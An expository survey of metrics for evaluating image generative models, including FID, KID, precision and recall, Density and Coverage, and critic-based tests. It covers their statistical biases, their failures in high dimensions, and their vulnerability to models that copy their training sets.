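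With 2,048 features, FID depends only on 2,048 means and about 2.1 million variances and covariances for each set of images.

### Kernel Inception Distance

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) is the squared maximum mean discrepancy between the two sets of Inception features. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, proposed it with the kernel

k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³,

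where d is the number of features. With a single feature, this multiplies out to 1 + 3xy + 3x²y² + x³y³. Averaging over independent pairs then gives

KID = 3(m₁ − m₁′)² + 3(m₂ − m₂′)² + (m₃ − m₃′)²,

where m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the averages of the feature, its square and its cube in real images, and m₁′, m₂′ and m₃′ are the same averages in generated images. With many features, KID also compares the averages of products of two or three of them. Unlike the Gaussian kernel, this polynomial kernel gives a discrepancy of zero whenever these averages agree, even if the distributions differ.

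KID responds weakly to changes in spread. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) took two samples of Gaussian data with 100 features and pulled one toward its mean by 5% to 25%. With 100 points per sample, a test based on KID detected the change less than a quarter of the time. Even with 1,000 points per sample, it detected the 5% change only 8% of the time, while a test that ignored the data would report a change 5% of the time. FID detected the 5% change 75% of the time with 1,000 points per sample. Another test, which measures how similar points are within each sample separately, detected it 99% of the time with only 100.

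The KID's kernel makes it insensitive to small contractions of the features. If each feature has variance 1, a 5% contraction adds only about 0.0003 to the KID, by a rough calculation, while the estimate's random variation with 100 points is about 0.0085. This is a serious weakness for evaluating GANs, because mode collapse often reduces the spread of the features.

### Different distributions with the same score

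Suppose a feature follows a standard Gaussian in real images, and a model produces only the values −1 and 1, each half the time. Both distributions have mean 0, variance 1 and an average cube of 0. FID and KID are therefore both zero, although the total variation distance between the distributions is 1.

Chen proves that for any distribution whose features vary at all and have finite variances, a different distribution exists with the same feature means and covariances, so the FID between the two is zero.

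To show that the problem extends to actual pictures, Chen started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted their pixels until the mean and covariance of their Inception features matched those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The results still looked like noise, but they had a better FID (24.7) than 512 held-out photographs (58.6). Their KID was also slightly better. On CIFAR-10, the same procedure produced noise with an FID of 31.1, compared with 76.0 for real images.

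The failure is somewhat less severe than these numbers make it look. With so few images, the score of the held-out photographs is almost entirely sampling error. The noise images' score doesn't include this error because Chen fitted them to the reference photographs.

A second experiment doesn't have this problem. Chen built a fake distribution of feature vectors that forms two clusters but has the same mean and covariance as real CIFAR-10 features, then drew fresh samples from it.

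| Vectors in each set | FID between two real sets | FID between a real set and the two-cluster fake |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 24.3 | 24.5 |
| 25,000 | 1.99 | 2.00 |

More data does not help FID here, because the means and covariances do not differ. But Chen's own test, which combines several measures of similarity within each sample, rejected the fake in all 20 repetitions at 2,000 vectors.

### Small samples raise FID

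The table also shows that FID estimates are too high, especially with small samples. Two real sets from the same distribution have a true FID of zero, but the estimate is about 24 with 2,000 vectors and about 2 with 25,000.

FID is biased upward because it cannot be negative. When both sets of images come from the same distribution, any error in the estimated means or covariances raises it above zero. With one feature and n points in each set, the squared difference between the two sample means averages 2σ²/n, and the squared difference between the two standard deviations averages about σ²/n, so the expected FID is about 3σ²/n. With d features, FID requires estimating about d²/2 variances and covariances. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that for Gaussian features the bias can be of order d²/n.

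Comparing all models with the same number of samples does not fully solve this, because the bias also depends on the model. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed cases in which the worse of two models usually gets the better estimated score at equal sample sizes. According to Chen, Li and colleagues, in one of these cases, which has 2,048 features, the estimates still rank the models in the wrong order at 50,000 samples, the usual number.

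The bias can also improve the score of a set that has lost variety. With 2,500 real vectors in each set, Chen measured an FID of 19.50, which fell to 19.43 when one set was shrunk by 10% toward its mean. The random errors in the two covariance estimates never match, and shrinking one set reduces how much this mismatch adds to FID. In a test with 128 features and 200 vectors per set, the more severe of two collapses received the worse FID in only 27 of 100 pairs, fewer than would be expected from guessing.

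Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, proposed a correction that relies on the bias being roughly proportional to 1/n. It computes FID at several sample sizes, fits a straight line to the results as a function of 1/n, and takes the line's value at 1/n = 0, which corresponds to infinitely many samples. Applied to the two rows of Chen's table, it gives 0.05 for the real sets, close to the true value of zero, and 0.04 for the two-cluster fake. The fake therefore still scores as well as real data after the correction removes the bias.

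The straight-line correction can also be too inaccurate, because the bias contains further terms in 1/n², 1/n³ and so on, which matter when there are many features. In a test by Chen, Li and colleagues with 5,000 Gaussian features and 100,000 samples, the true distance was 5. The ordinary estimate was 37.9, and the straight-line correction gave −9.1, which is impossible for a distance. A new method that estimates the further terms separately gave 4.9.

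Ignoring constant factors, reaching a fixed error with d features takes about d² samples for the ordinary estimate, d^(3/2) for the straight-line correction, and d for the new method. With 2,048 features, that is about 4 million, 93,000 and 2,000 samples. The proofs assume Gaussian features, but the method also did well on ImageNet. For each of three feature networks, either this method or a curved version of the extrapolation had the lowest average error at 50,000 samples, judged against estimates from 300,000.

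Corrections help less when data is scarce. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) evaluates generated medical images for small groups of patients. Extrapolating from 150 images closed only 36% of the gap between the small-sample and full-sample scores.

Bias is simpler to remove from KID. Its usual estimate leaves out each image's similarity to itself, which makes the expected value correct at any sample size, though individual estimates can fall slightly below zero. Bińkowski and colleagues proved that no unbiased estimate exists for FID. KID's estimate is still noisy, however, and this noise gives it low power to detect changes in spread.

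### Why copying improves the score

Evaluators usually compute the real means and covariances from the training set. A resampler that returns every training image once therefore matches them exactly and gets an FID of zero. The noisy copier does almost as well, because slight noise hardly changes the features.

Storing a small part of the training set is enough for an excellent score. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) treated random ImageNet training images as if a model had generated them and compared them with the full training set of 1.2 million. The FID was 4.13 for 10,000 images, 1.37 for 30,000 and 0.85 for 50,000. Yang and colleagues measured an FID of 1.68 for 50,000 validation images. The generators they tested that were not trained directly on such distances all scored 1.01 or higher.

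Real training images may score better than real validation images partly because Inception-v3 was trained on ImageNet's training set. The Inception Score shows a similar gap, about 331 for training images and 232 for validation images, which suggests that the network makes more confident predictions on images it was trained on.

*On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) describes a public competition with prize money and more than 11,000 submissions, in which some participants deliberately memorized training images to lower their FID. The organizers responded with a version of FID that adds a penalty for memorization.

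Copying training images still does not score worse than generalizing when the reference is a held-out set, even though the copies no longer match the reference exactly. As with the Wasserstein distance, a resampler that returns each training image once scores as well on average as a perfect model that generates the same number of images, provided that the feature network treats training and held-out images alike.

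A held-out reference does help detect memorization when the training set is small. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports FID for a diffusion model trained on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, computed against all 60,000 images in the collection, most of which were not in the training set. FID fell during training until the model began to memorize, then gradually rose. The thesis attributes the rise to a loss of variety. With a larger training set, copying would lose less variety, so FID would rise less.

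A model that copies its training images can even get a better FID than one that has just stopped copying. In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (October 2026) reported results for diffusion models of four sizes trained on between 10 and 100,000 ImageNet images. They counted a generated image as memorized if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

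While the models were still memorizing, FID fell as the training set grew, because a larger set of copies covers more of the distribution. FID rose to a local maximum just after memorization stopped, when the models produced new but blurred images. With more training data, the images became sharper and FID fell again. FID correctly penalizes blur, but near this transition a lower score can mean more copying and less generalization.

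### Choice of feature network

Inception-v3 learned to recognize objects, and ignoring texture and sharpness helps with that task. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out that people are sensitive to these properties. Replacing the network can also change how models rank. Among the top 500 eligible entries in the competition that *On Training Sample Memorization* describes, switching between two networks moved an entry's rank by 18.9% on average.

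Stein and colleagues (2023) were an important influence on the move away from Inception-v3. Vashist and colleagues cite earlier work for the finding that Inception features align poorly with human judgments of image quality. Two replacements are now common, and *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) reports both next to FID and KID:

- **FD-DINOv2** applies the FID formula to features from DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels.
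- **CMMD** is a maximum mean discrepancy with a Gaussian kernel, computed on features from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions.

FD-DINOv2 and CMMD can disagree. On captioned COCO photographs, the paper's method scored best on FD-DINOv2 for one generator, but two competing methods scored better on CMMD. The paper treats CMMD as the more independent measure in this case because that generator works in a space built on DINOv2 features.

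Yang and colleagues show how much the Fréchet distance depends on the network that supplies the features. They continued training an image generator to minimize this distance directly, using features from a different network each time. They then scored every version with six networks, dividing each distance by the distance for real validation images and averaging the six ratios. Real validation images therefore score exactly 1.

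| Network used for the extra training | FID | Average over six networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 |
| SigLIP 2 (similar to CLIP) | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| Real validation images, for comparison | 1.68 | 1.00 |

The version of the generator with the lowest FID did not produce the best pictures. Versions trained further on newer features showed better object structure, although their FID was worse than before that training. Many recent generators already score better on FID than real photographs do, but in a preference study people still chose real images more often than those of the strongest generator tested.

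New features do not remove the other problems. FD-DINOv2 still compares only means and covariances. Chen fitted a Gaussian to features from DINO, an earlier network of the same kind, and vectors drawn from it scored 34, better than the 76 for held-out real features. CMMD uses a Gaussian kernel, so the distance between two different feature distributions cannot be exactly zero, but it shares the maximum mean discrepancy's insensitivity to fine detail.

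### The case for these scores

The scores take little compute and apply to every family of image generators. They require one pretrained network and tens of thousands of images, without access to the model's probabilities. *AdvFD* (2026) still describes Fréchet distances as standard tools for evaluating image generation.

They also work well in many ordinary comparisons, including several of Chen's. When the number of denoising steps in a CIFAR-10 diffusion model increased from 5 to 15 to 25, its FID fell from 173.6 to 138.3 to 130.8, approaching the 121.0 for real images at the same sample size. Its KID fell as well. FID was also the most sensitive of the compared scores to missing categories. With only 200 images per set, it detected the absence of 2 of CIFAR-10's 10 classes 93% of the time. Pai and colleagues used results from smaller models to predict the FID of a larger model trained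 on 250,000 images, and came within 15% of the measured value.

FID is more trustworthy for models that had no chance to optimize it. Its defenders can argue that nobody encounters Chen's optimized noise in practice, but this argument has been weaker since researchers began training on FID itself. Yang and colleagues minimized FID to turn JiT-H, a generator that normally takes 50 steps, into a one-step generator. The model's FID improved from 1.97 to 0.72, but its six-network average worsened from 7.66 to 10.18.

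Some apparent failures of FID arise because it compares distributions rather than rating individual images. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) studied Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, with COCO as the reference. More denoising steps improved the images according to ImageReward, a network that predicts human preferences, but raised FID, which indicates a worse match to the reference. Two thirds of the increase came from a single direction in feature space, which ran from cluttered scenes toward pictures of one simple subject. The rise correctly reflected that the model's images were becoming less like COCO's typical scenes. For judging generalization, this sensitivity to the whole distribution is an advantage over scores that rate each picture separately.

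How closely FID follows fidelity and coverage also depends on the reference images. Across six data sets, *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) found that FID followed fidelity more closely when the reference images were concentrated in feature space, and coverage more closely when they were dispersed.

A single number also cannot show whether a model's images are unrealistic or lack variety. Chen varied a diffusion model's guidance, a setting that makes each image match its requested category more strongly. For one ImageNet category, the FID was 40.9 at the lowest setting and 38.4 at the highest. The images at the lowest setting were varied, but many looked unlike real ones, while those at the highest had lost most of their variety.

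## Precision and recall from nearest neighbors

FID can give the same score to models with opposite faults. Suppose a feature follows a standard Gaussian in real images, and two models match its mean but have standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5. Both get an FID of 0.25. The first model leaves out unusual images, while the second produces too many extreme ones. In the second model, 18% of values lie more than 2 from the mean, compared with 5% in real images. The same problem arises outside images. *Scalable Single-Cell Gene Expression Generation with Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) reports precision and recall because the maximum mean discrepancy and the Wasserstein distance don't separate the two.

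Ideal precision is the share of generated samples that p could have produced, and ideal recall is the share of real data that q could have produced. The one-image model has a precision of 1 and a recall near 0.

### Comparing clusters

Sajjadi and colleagues introduced a practical version in 2018. As Thanh-Tung and Tran describe it, the method pools real and generated points and sorts them into clusters with k-means. It then compares the share of real points, pᵢ, with the share of generated points, qᵢ, in each cluster i. The result is a curve, with one point for each λ above 0:

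precision(λ) = Σ min(λpᵢ, qᵢ) and recall(λ) = Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ/λ).

A large λ gives the highest precision on the curve and a small λ the highest recall. For the earlier model that makes 90% of its animal pictures cats when the true share is 50%, two clusters (cats and other animals) give these values:

| λ | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 |

The wrong proportions show up in the middle of the curve, but the highest precision and recall, at its endpoints, are both 1. Most later measures report only one precision and one recall. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) shows that several of these measures correspond to the endpoints of such curves.

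Clusters are also coarse. Thanh-Tung and Tran point out that a model can do well by storing one training example per cluster.

### Drawing balls around points

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replaced the clusters with nearest neighbors in 2019. Their method works as follows:

1. Map the real and generated images into a feature space.
2. For each real point, find the distance to its k-th nearest real neighbor, and draw a ball with that radius around the point.
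3. Precision is the share of generated points that fall inside at least one ball.
4. For recall, swap the roles. Draw the balls around generated points, using distances between generated points, and count the share of real points inside at least one.

They used k = 3 and 50,000 images of each kind. The balls are small where real data are dense and large where real data are sparse, so the method does not need a fixed distance threshold.

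Researchers still report precision and recall alongside FID, and together they can show how a model has improved. In *ROMS-IMLE*, Vashist and Li (2026) trained an image generator on about 1,000 flower photographs. Changing the loss function cut its FID from 31.2 to 13.9. Precision rose from 0.79 to 0.93, but recall only from 0.72 to 0.73, which suggests that nearly all of the gain was in fidelity.

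### How one outlier produces perfect recall

Suppose the real data are the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. A model generates 0.8, 1.1, 1.4 and 20, so it has learned only the region around 1 and has made one bad mistake. With k = 1, the balls for recall are:

| Generated point | Distance to nearest generated point | Ball | Real points inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 to 1.4 | 1 |
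| 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 to 1.7 | None |
| 20 | 18.6 | 1.4 to 38.6 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

Recall is 6/6, but it would be 1/6 without the outlier. Precision is 3/4, and it would approach 1 if the model produced many more points near 1 and still only one outlier.

Thanh-Tung and Tran construct an extreme case in which two generated images are enough to make precision and recall against the training set both 1. The images are copies of the two training examples farthest from each other, and k is 1, so the ball around each one reaches every training example.

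Outliers in the real data inflate fidelity scores in the same way. In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) examined 50,000 images generated by a normalizing flow trained on CIFAR-10. About 97% of the balls around real images contained no generated image, but four balls contained more than 10,000 each. Those four balls were centered on odd real images, including a mostly gray picture of a ship and a picture of a horse that seems to have two legs.

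### Density and Coverage

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed two replacements that use only the balls around real points:

- **Density** counts how many balls each generated point falls in, averages the counts and divides by k.
- **Coverage**, with a capital letter to distinguish the score from the general goal, is the share of real points whose ball contains at least one generated point.

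In the number example, each real point's ball has a radius of 1. Only the balls around 1 and 2 contain generated points, so Coverage is 2/6, a much fairer score than perfect recall. Coverage does not put balls around generated points, so a generated outlier cannot raise the score.

Density is less successful. The generated points fall in 1, 2, 2 and 0 balls, which gives a Density of 5/4. A perfect model averages about 1, so this model scores higher than a perfect one even though a quarter of its output is wrong. This happens because points that fall in many balls make up for points that fall in none.

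Coverage also has a known expected value for a perfect model. A real point's ball contains no generated points only if the point's k nearest neighbors, among real and generated points together, are all real. With equally many real and generated points from the same distribution, this happens with probability about 1/2^k. Expected Coverage with k = 5 is therefore about 1 − 1/32, or 0.97, in any dimension. Precision and recall have no such fixed value. For two sets of 10,000 points from the same 32-dimensional Gaussian, Salvy and colleagues report a precision of 0.77, a recall of 0.78, and a value of 0.96 for both Density and Coverage.

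### Two Gaussians in high dimensions

A more serious failure needs no outliers. Let the real data be standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and let the generated data also be Gaussian with mean 0, but with standard deviation s in every coordinate. Keep the number of points fixed and let d grow. The squared distance between two points, divided by d, approaches the average squared difference in one coordinate:

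- 2 for two real points
- 1 + s² for a real point and a generated point
- 2s² for two generated points

Because distances concentrate in high dimensions, all pairs of the same kind end up at nearly the same distance. The ball around every real point therefore has a squared radius of about 2d, whatever k is. Every generated point is at a squared distance of about (1 + s²)d from every real point, so it falls inside the balls if

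1 + s² < 2, which means s < 1.

For recall, the balls around generated points have a squared radius of about 2s²d. A real point falls inside them if

1 + s² < 2s², which means s > 1.

| | Precision approaches | Recall approaches |
|---|---|---|
| s below 1 | 1 | 0 |
| s above 1 | 0 | 1 |

This is also true for s = 0.99 and s = 1.01 if d is large enough. By a rough calculation with d = 3,072, k = 3 and 50,000 points of each kind, a difference of 5% is enough. At s = 0.95, precision is close to 1 and recall is close to 0, and at s = 1.05 the reverse holds. Yet both models are equally far from p in the 2-Wasserstein distance, on which FID is based.

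Density and Coverage do not solve this problem. The gray image at the mean of p is about 55 from each real point, while the balls have a radius of about 75, so the image lies inside nearly all of them. A model that returns only this image has precision and Coverage of 1. With k = 5, its Density is about 50,000/5 = 10,000.

The density of p is high near the center, which could justify the high precision for s below 1, but at s = 0.95 the model almost never produces a point in the thin shell that contains nearly all real samples.

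### The same asymmetry in photographs

In *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity*, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2023) discovered this asymmetry in experiments with spheres, cubes and Gaussians. Larger samples reduced the asymmetry in 16 dimensions but made no visible difference above 64 dimensions.

They also give two proofs for spheres, each of which contains an error. Two random points on a sphere of radius R are equally likely to be closer or farther apart than √2 R, whatever the dimension. One proof treats the probability that they are closer as vanishing in high dimensions, and the other does the same for the probability that they are farther apart. The Gaussian argument doesn't depend on either step, and it carries over to two spheres whose radii differ by a fixed percentage.

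In a test with real images, they treated training images from CelebA (a collection of celebrity faces) and CIFAR-10 as if a model had generated them, and compared them with test images. In one experiment, they moved the image features toward or away from their mean. Precision stayed high when the features moved toward the mean and collapsed when they moved away, and recall did the opposite.

In another experiment, they changed the contrast of the photographs. Washed-out photographs with 40% of their original contrast had higher precision than unaltered ones. Heavily overexposed photographs had higher recall than washed-out ones, although the subjects in both sets were equally varied.

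They correct precision by taking the smaller of ordinary precision and the share of generated points whose own balls contain a real point, and call the result symPrecision. In the Gaussian case, this share approaches 0 for s below 1 and 1 for s above 1, while precision approaches 0 for s above 1, so symPrecision approaches 0 on both sides. The corresponding symRecall is the smaller of recall and Coverage. On the photographs, both scores fell more evenly as contrast moved above or below normal.

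The correction can fail when the data form several clusters. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) gives an example built from two spheres, where the model's sphere is too small in one cluster and too large in the other. Ordinary precision then wrongly accepts points from the first cluster, and the reversed measure wrongly accepts points from the second, so the minimum of the two measures stays above zero even though the real and generated data share no points.

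### Thirty criteria, twelve measures

In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) argue that all current fidelity and coverage measures are flawed. They collected known failures from earlier papers, added some of their own, and turned them into simple tests on artificial data, mostly with 1,000 points. The tests include shifted Gaussians, a single outlier, missing clusters, invented clusters and concentric spheres. They automatically checked each of six pairs of measures against 30 pass-or-fail criteria. Some criteria require the score to move in the right direction, and others require it to be within 0.05 of the correct value.

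No measure passed all 30:

| Pair | Fidelity measure | Coverage measure |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall | 11 | 9 |
| Density and Coverage | 18 | 13 |
| symPrecision and symRecall | 10 | 9 |

The other three pairs, including one from Alaa and colleagues, passed between 9 and 13 each. All twelve measures failed the same seven criteria.

All of these metrics failed a test with two Gaussians whose means differ by 6 standard deviations in one coordinate and agree in up to 1,000 others. The two distributions hardly overlap, but with 1,000 shared coordinates the shift adds only 36 to a squared distance between samples that averages about 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 90.

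Another example uses two cubes with sides of length 1 that share 20% of their volume, so precision and recall should both be 0.2. In 64 dimensions, the cubes must overlap along 97.5% of each side to share that much volume. Most points of each cube lie outside the other, but by too little for distance-based measures to detect.

The criteria are open to dispute. Räisä and colleagues require high fidelity for a Gaussian narrower than the real one, because the real distribution contains it, but low fidelity for a sphere smaller than the real one, because the two surfaces do not touch. In high dimensions a Gaussian is almost a sphere, so a measure based on distances can hardly satisfy both requirements. Räisä and colleagues respond to such objections that every measure would still be inadequate if a few flawed tests were removed, and the counts support this.

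They don't claim that a measure has to pass every test to be useful. They advise using these scores only to compare models, never to judge a model's quality in absolute terms, and checking how much the results depend on the size of the data set.

### Newer measures

In response, Salvy and colleagues proposed Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage in 2025, which limit how much any one point can contribute. Clipped Density shrinks every ball larger than the median ball to the median size, caps each generated point's score at 1, and divides the average by the score of real data. This removes the effect of odd real images. The normalizing flow with the four huge balls had a Density of 2.47 and a Clipped Density of 0.00.

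Clipped Coverage counts up to k generated points in the ball around each real point, so a region with too few generated points lowers the score even if it isn't empty. A further correction makes the score fall in proportion to the share of bad samples.

When Salvy and colleagues replaced part of a set of CIFAR-10 images with noise, both scores fell by the share replaced, so they read the scores as absolute grades. The best CIFAR-10 generators they tested scored about 0.4, which they call equivalent to 40% good samples and 60% bad ones. The bad samples in their test were noise, which is as bad as a sample can be. A slight fault shared by every picture could produce the same score, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of the pictures look wrong.

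Clipped Coverage passed only 14 of the 30 tests under the original criteria. Salvy and colleagues dispute four of its failures. In two of them, the score for identical distributions was 0.947 or 0.941, just below the required 0.95. In the other two, Clipped Coverage failed because its score fell when a model generated clusters absent from the real data. Salvy and colleagues argue that the score should fall in this case, because fewer generated points are left for the real clusters.

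Clipping does not fix the high-dimensional asymmetry. *GICDM* traces much of the remaining trouble to hubs, points that are among the nearest neighbors of unusually many others. In Gaussian data, the squared distance between two points is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the center, so points slightly closer to the center are closer to everything. The method changes the distances before computing any score:

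1. It lengthens distances around real points in dense regions and shortens them in sparse ones, until every real point has the same average distance to its neighbors.
2. It rescales the distances from each generated point so that the point's average distance to its real neighbors matches that common value.
3. It rejects a generated point if this took a very different amount of rescaling than its real neighbors needed. The method runs this check with two neighborhood sizes, since a misplaced point can pass at one size by coincidence.

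The gray image would fail the last step, because it is much closer to real points than they are to each other.

With these distances, Clipped Density passed 23 of the 30 criteria instead of 18, and Clipped Coverage passed 22 instead of 18. The correction also reversed a wrong result on ImageNet, where guidance had raised one diffusion model's Clipped Coverage from 0.64 to 0.83 even though guidance normally reduces variety. With the correction, guidance lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.55. Clipped Density's correlation with how often people mistook generated images for real ones stayed the same or improved on three of four image datasets. On the fourth, a set of faces, the correlation was not significant. The correction works only with measures that are already robust to outliers in the real data.

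### Copies of the training set

A measure could pass all of these tests and still fail to detect memorization. If the training set serves as the real data, a model that copies all of it scores 1 on precision, recall and Coverage, because each copied image sits at the center of a ball. Thanh-Tung and Tran note that both the clustering and the nearest-neighbor versions give such a model perfect or near-perfect scores. Salvy and colleagues list memorization among the things their clipped scores do not measure.

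A held-out set helps only if it is large compared with the training set. With N held-out images and M distinct training images, the expected Coverage of a model that returns every training image is about

1 − (N / (N + M))^k.

If the held-out set were ten times as large as the training set, the copier's coverage would be 0.38 for k = 5, well below the 0.97 of a perfect model that generated as many images as the held-out set contains. But developers usually keep most of their data for training. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, the copier leaves about one test image in 7,800 uncovered, the same as a perfect model that generates 50,000 images. Detecting the copies requires measuring how close generated images are to the training set in particular.

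## Neural networks trained to tell generated data from real data

FID, precision and recall fix in advance which differences between images count, whereas a critic learns them from the data. The critic is a neural network trained to tell real images from generated ones, and the better it does this, the worse the generative model. Every GAN already contains such a network, its discriminator, but *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) recommends training a new one on held-out images, because the discriminator may have overfitted to quirks of its own generator.

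### Two ways to score a critic

The **neural net divergence** is the integral probability metric whose test functions, called critics, are neural networks of a fixed size. It is the largest gap any critic can achieve between its average outputs on real and generated data. Searching all critics is infeasible, so the evaluator trains one by gradient descent to widen this gap and reports its final value.

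A **classifier two-sample test** reports accuracy on new images instead. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe five steps:

1. Collect equal numbers of held-out real images and generated images, and label each one real or generated.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Check whether the accuracy is higher than chance can explain.

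If q equals p, every classifier is right half the time on average, and its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) for n test images. With 10,000 test images, the standard deviation is half a percentage point, so an accuracy above about 50.8% is significant at the 5% level. According to the formula for the test's power, the test detects a classifier with a true accuracy of 52% about 99% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 51% about 64% of the time.

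Take the earlier model that makes 90% of its animal pictures cats when the true share is 50%. The best classifier calls every cat generated and every other animal real. It is right about 90% of the generated pictures and 50% of the real ones, for an accuracy of 70%. In general,

best possible accuracy = ½ + ½ TV(p, q),

and the total variation distance here is 0.4. A classifier with a true accuracy of a therefore proves that the total variation distance is at least 2a − 1, however the classifier works.

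The classifier's outputs also show where the model goes wrong. If c(x) is the ideal classifier's probability that x is real, then c(x) / (1 − c(x)) equals the weight p(x)/q(x). In the example, this weight is 0.56 for cats and 5 for other animals, which the model produces at a fifth of the proper rate. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) uses the distribution of these weights to diagnose a model's faults without using the model's likelihood.

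The two scores differ in how they handle overfitting by the critic. Test accuracy reflects only patterns that carry over to new images. The neural net divergence is usually computed on the same held-out images the critic trained on, so the critic can raise it by memorizing them. As a result, even a perfect model gets a score above zero.

Test accuracy can still expose a resampler, but only through repeated images. Suppose the resampler stores CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and the evaluator draws 10,000 images from it and trains the classifier on half of them. About 9.5% of the other half will exactly repeat images the classifier was trained on. A classifier that labels those repeats as generated and everything else as real has an accuracy of 54.8%, more than nine standard deviations above chance. To do this, it would have to memorize individual images, which ordinary training may not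 achieve.

### Why a limited critic can miss a lack of variety

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that a critic of limited size cannot tell p from a large enough set of stored examples. Let the critics have N parameters and outputs between 0 and 1, and let p_m be a resampler that stores m examples from p. If

m ≥ C N log(LN/ε) / ε²,

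then with high probability no critic of this size achieves a gap of more than ε between p and p_m. Here C is a constant, and L limits how fast a critic's output changes with its parameters. Leaving out ε and L, about N log N stored examples are enough.

The proof has three steps. First, for a single fixed critic, the average output over m random examples differs from the average under p by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2mε²). Second, the probability that at least one critic in a finite collection shows such a difference is at most the size of the collection times this number. Third, a finite collection is enough, because a tiny change in the parameters hardly changes the output, so a grid of roughly (LN/ε)^N critics includes a close match for every possible critic. The logarithm of the grid's size is N log(LN/ε), and 2mε² has to exceed this for the total probability to be small,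 which gives the bound.

The critics can also be counted more crudely, without the grid. If a computer stores each parameter in 32 bits, there are at most 2^(32N) critics, and the first two steps give m of about 11N/ε². For ε = 0.1, no critic with a million parameters can tell the output of a model that stores 1.1 billion examples from real data. Arora and colleagues point out that giving the critic more training data does not help, because the critic is limited by its size.

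The same inequality means the divergence can be estimated from a manageable number of samples. If no critic's average over m samples is off by more than ε, the gap between m real and m generated samples is within 2ε of the true gap. The data's dimension affects the number of samples needed only through the size of the critic. This is a special case of a result by Aiyer and colleagues for test classes of finite complexity. The guarantee would not hold for a measure that could detect every missing image.

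The theorem gives a number of stored examples that is enough to fool the critics, but the smallest sufficient number may be close to this or far lower. By the crude count, the theorem guarantees that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are enough only for critics with up to about 45 parameters at ε = 0.1. It therefore leaves open whether a critic with a million parameters can detect a model that copies CIFAR-10.

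Yang and E, whose simplified GAN generalizes if training stops early, regard the critic's insensitivity as an advantage. In evaluation it is a drawback, because the aim is to detect memorization. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) designs critics for a particular class of generators, so that a small gap implies a small Wasserstein distance for every model in the class. An evaluator who compares arbitrary models, including resamplers, cannot rely on this guarantee. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (2022) uses pseudorandom generators to argue that a model can fool neural network critics without learning the distribution.

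According to *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025), a language model that nearly minimizes the usual training loss produces text that no recurrent network up to a given size can distinguish from the training data over a window of k tokens.

### A benchmark that copying should not win

Gulrajani and colleagues proposed the neural net divergence as a benchmark because it can use a very large sample from the model. They show that a measure needing only a small sample can penalize copying only slightly. If m generated images are always enough to estimate a measure to within ε, then replacing a good model with m² stored samples from it changes the measure by less than 2ε. This is because m draws from m² stored images probably contain no repeats, so they look like m draws from the good model. A measure that penalizes copying 50,000 images must therefore use more than about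 224 generated images.

The critic is a convolutional network with roughly a million parameters, and its training uses about 25 million generated images. A resampler with 50,000 images would repeat each one about 500 times, so the critic could learn to recognize individual images. Its training objective comes from WGAN-GP, a type of GAN. Unlike accuracy, this objective still distinguishes between models after the critic has learned to separate real from generated images perfectly.

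On CIFAR-10, they compared a trained GAN with a resampler that copies the training set:

| Measure | GAN | Copying the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score (higher is better) | 6.49 | 11.3 |
| FID against test images (lower is better) | 38.6 | 5.63 |
| Neural net divergence against training images (lower is better) | 12.8 | 0.0002 |
| Neural net divergence against test images (lower is better) | 12.9 | 14.7 |

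The results favor the GAN only in the last row. A model that copies its training set scores almost perfectly when the critic uses that same set as its real images, so the benchmark depends on held-out data.

A second experiment used ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels to measure how many training images a model must memorize to outscore a well-trained GAN. Memorizing 32 images was enough under the Inception Score, and 1,024 under FID. The neural net divergence required more than a million images with the full critic, and 32,768 with a critic that had a quarter as many channels per layer. The required number was higher with the larger critic, as the theorem suggests.

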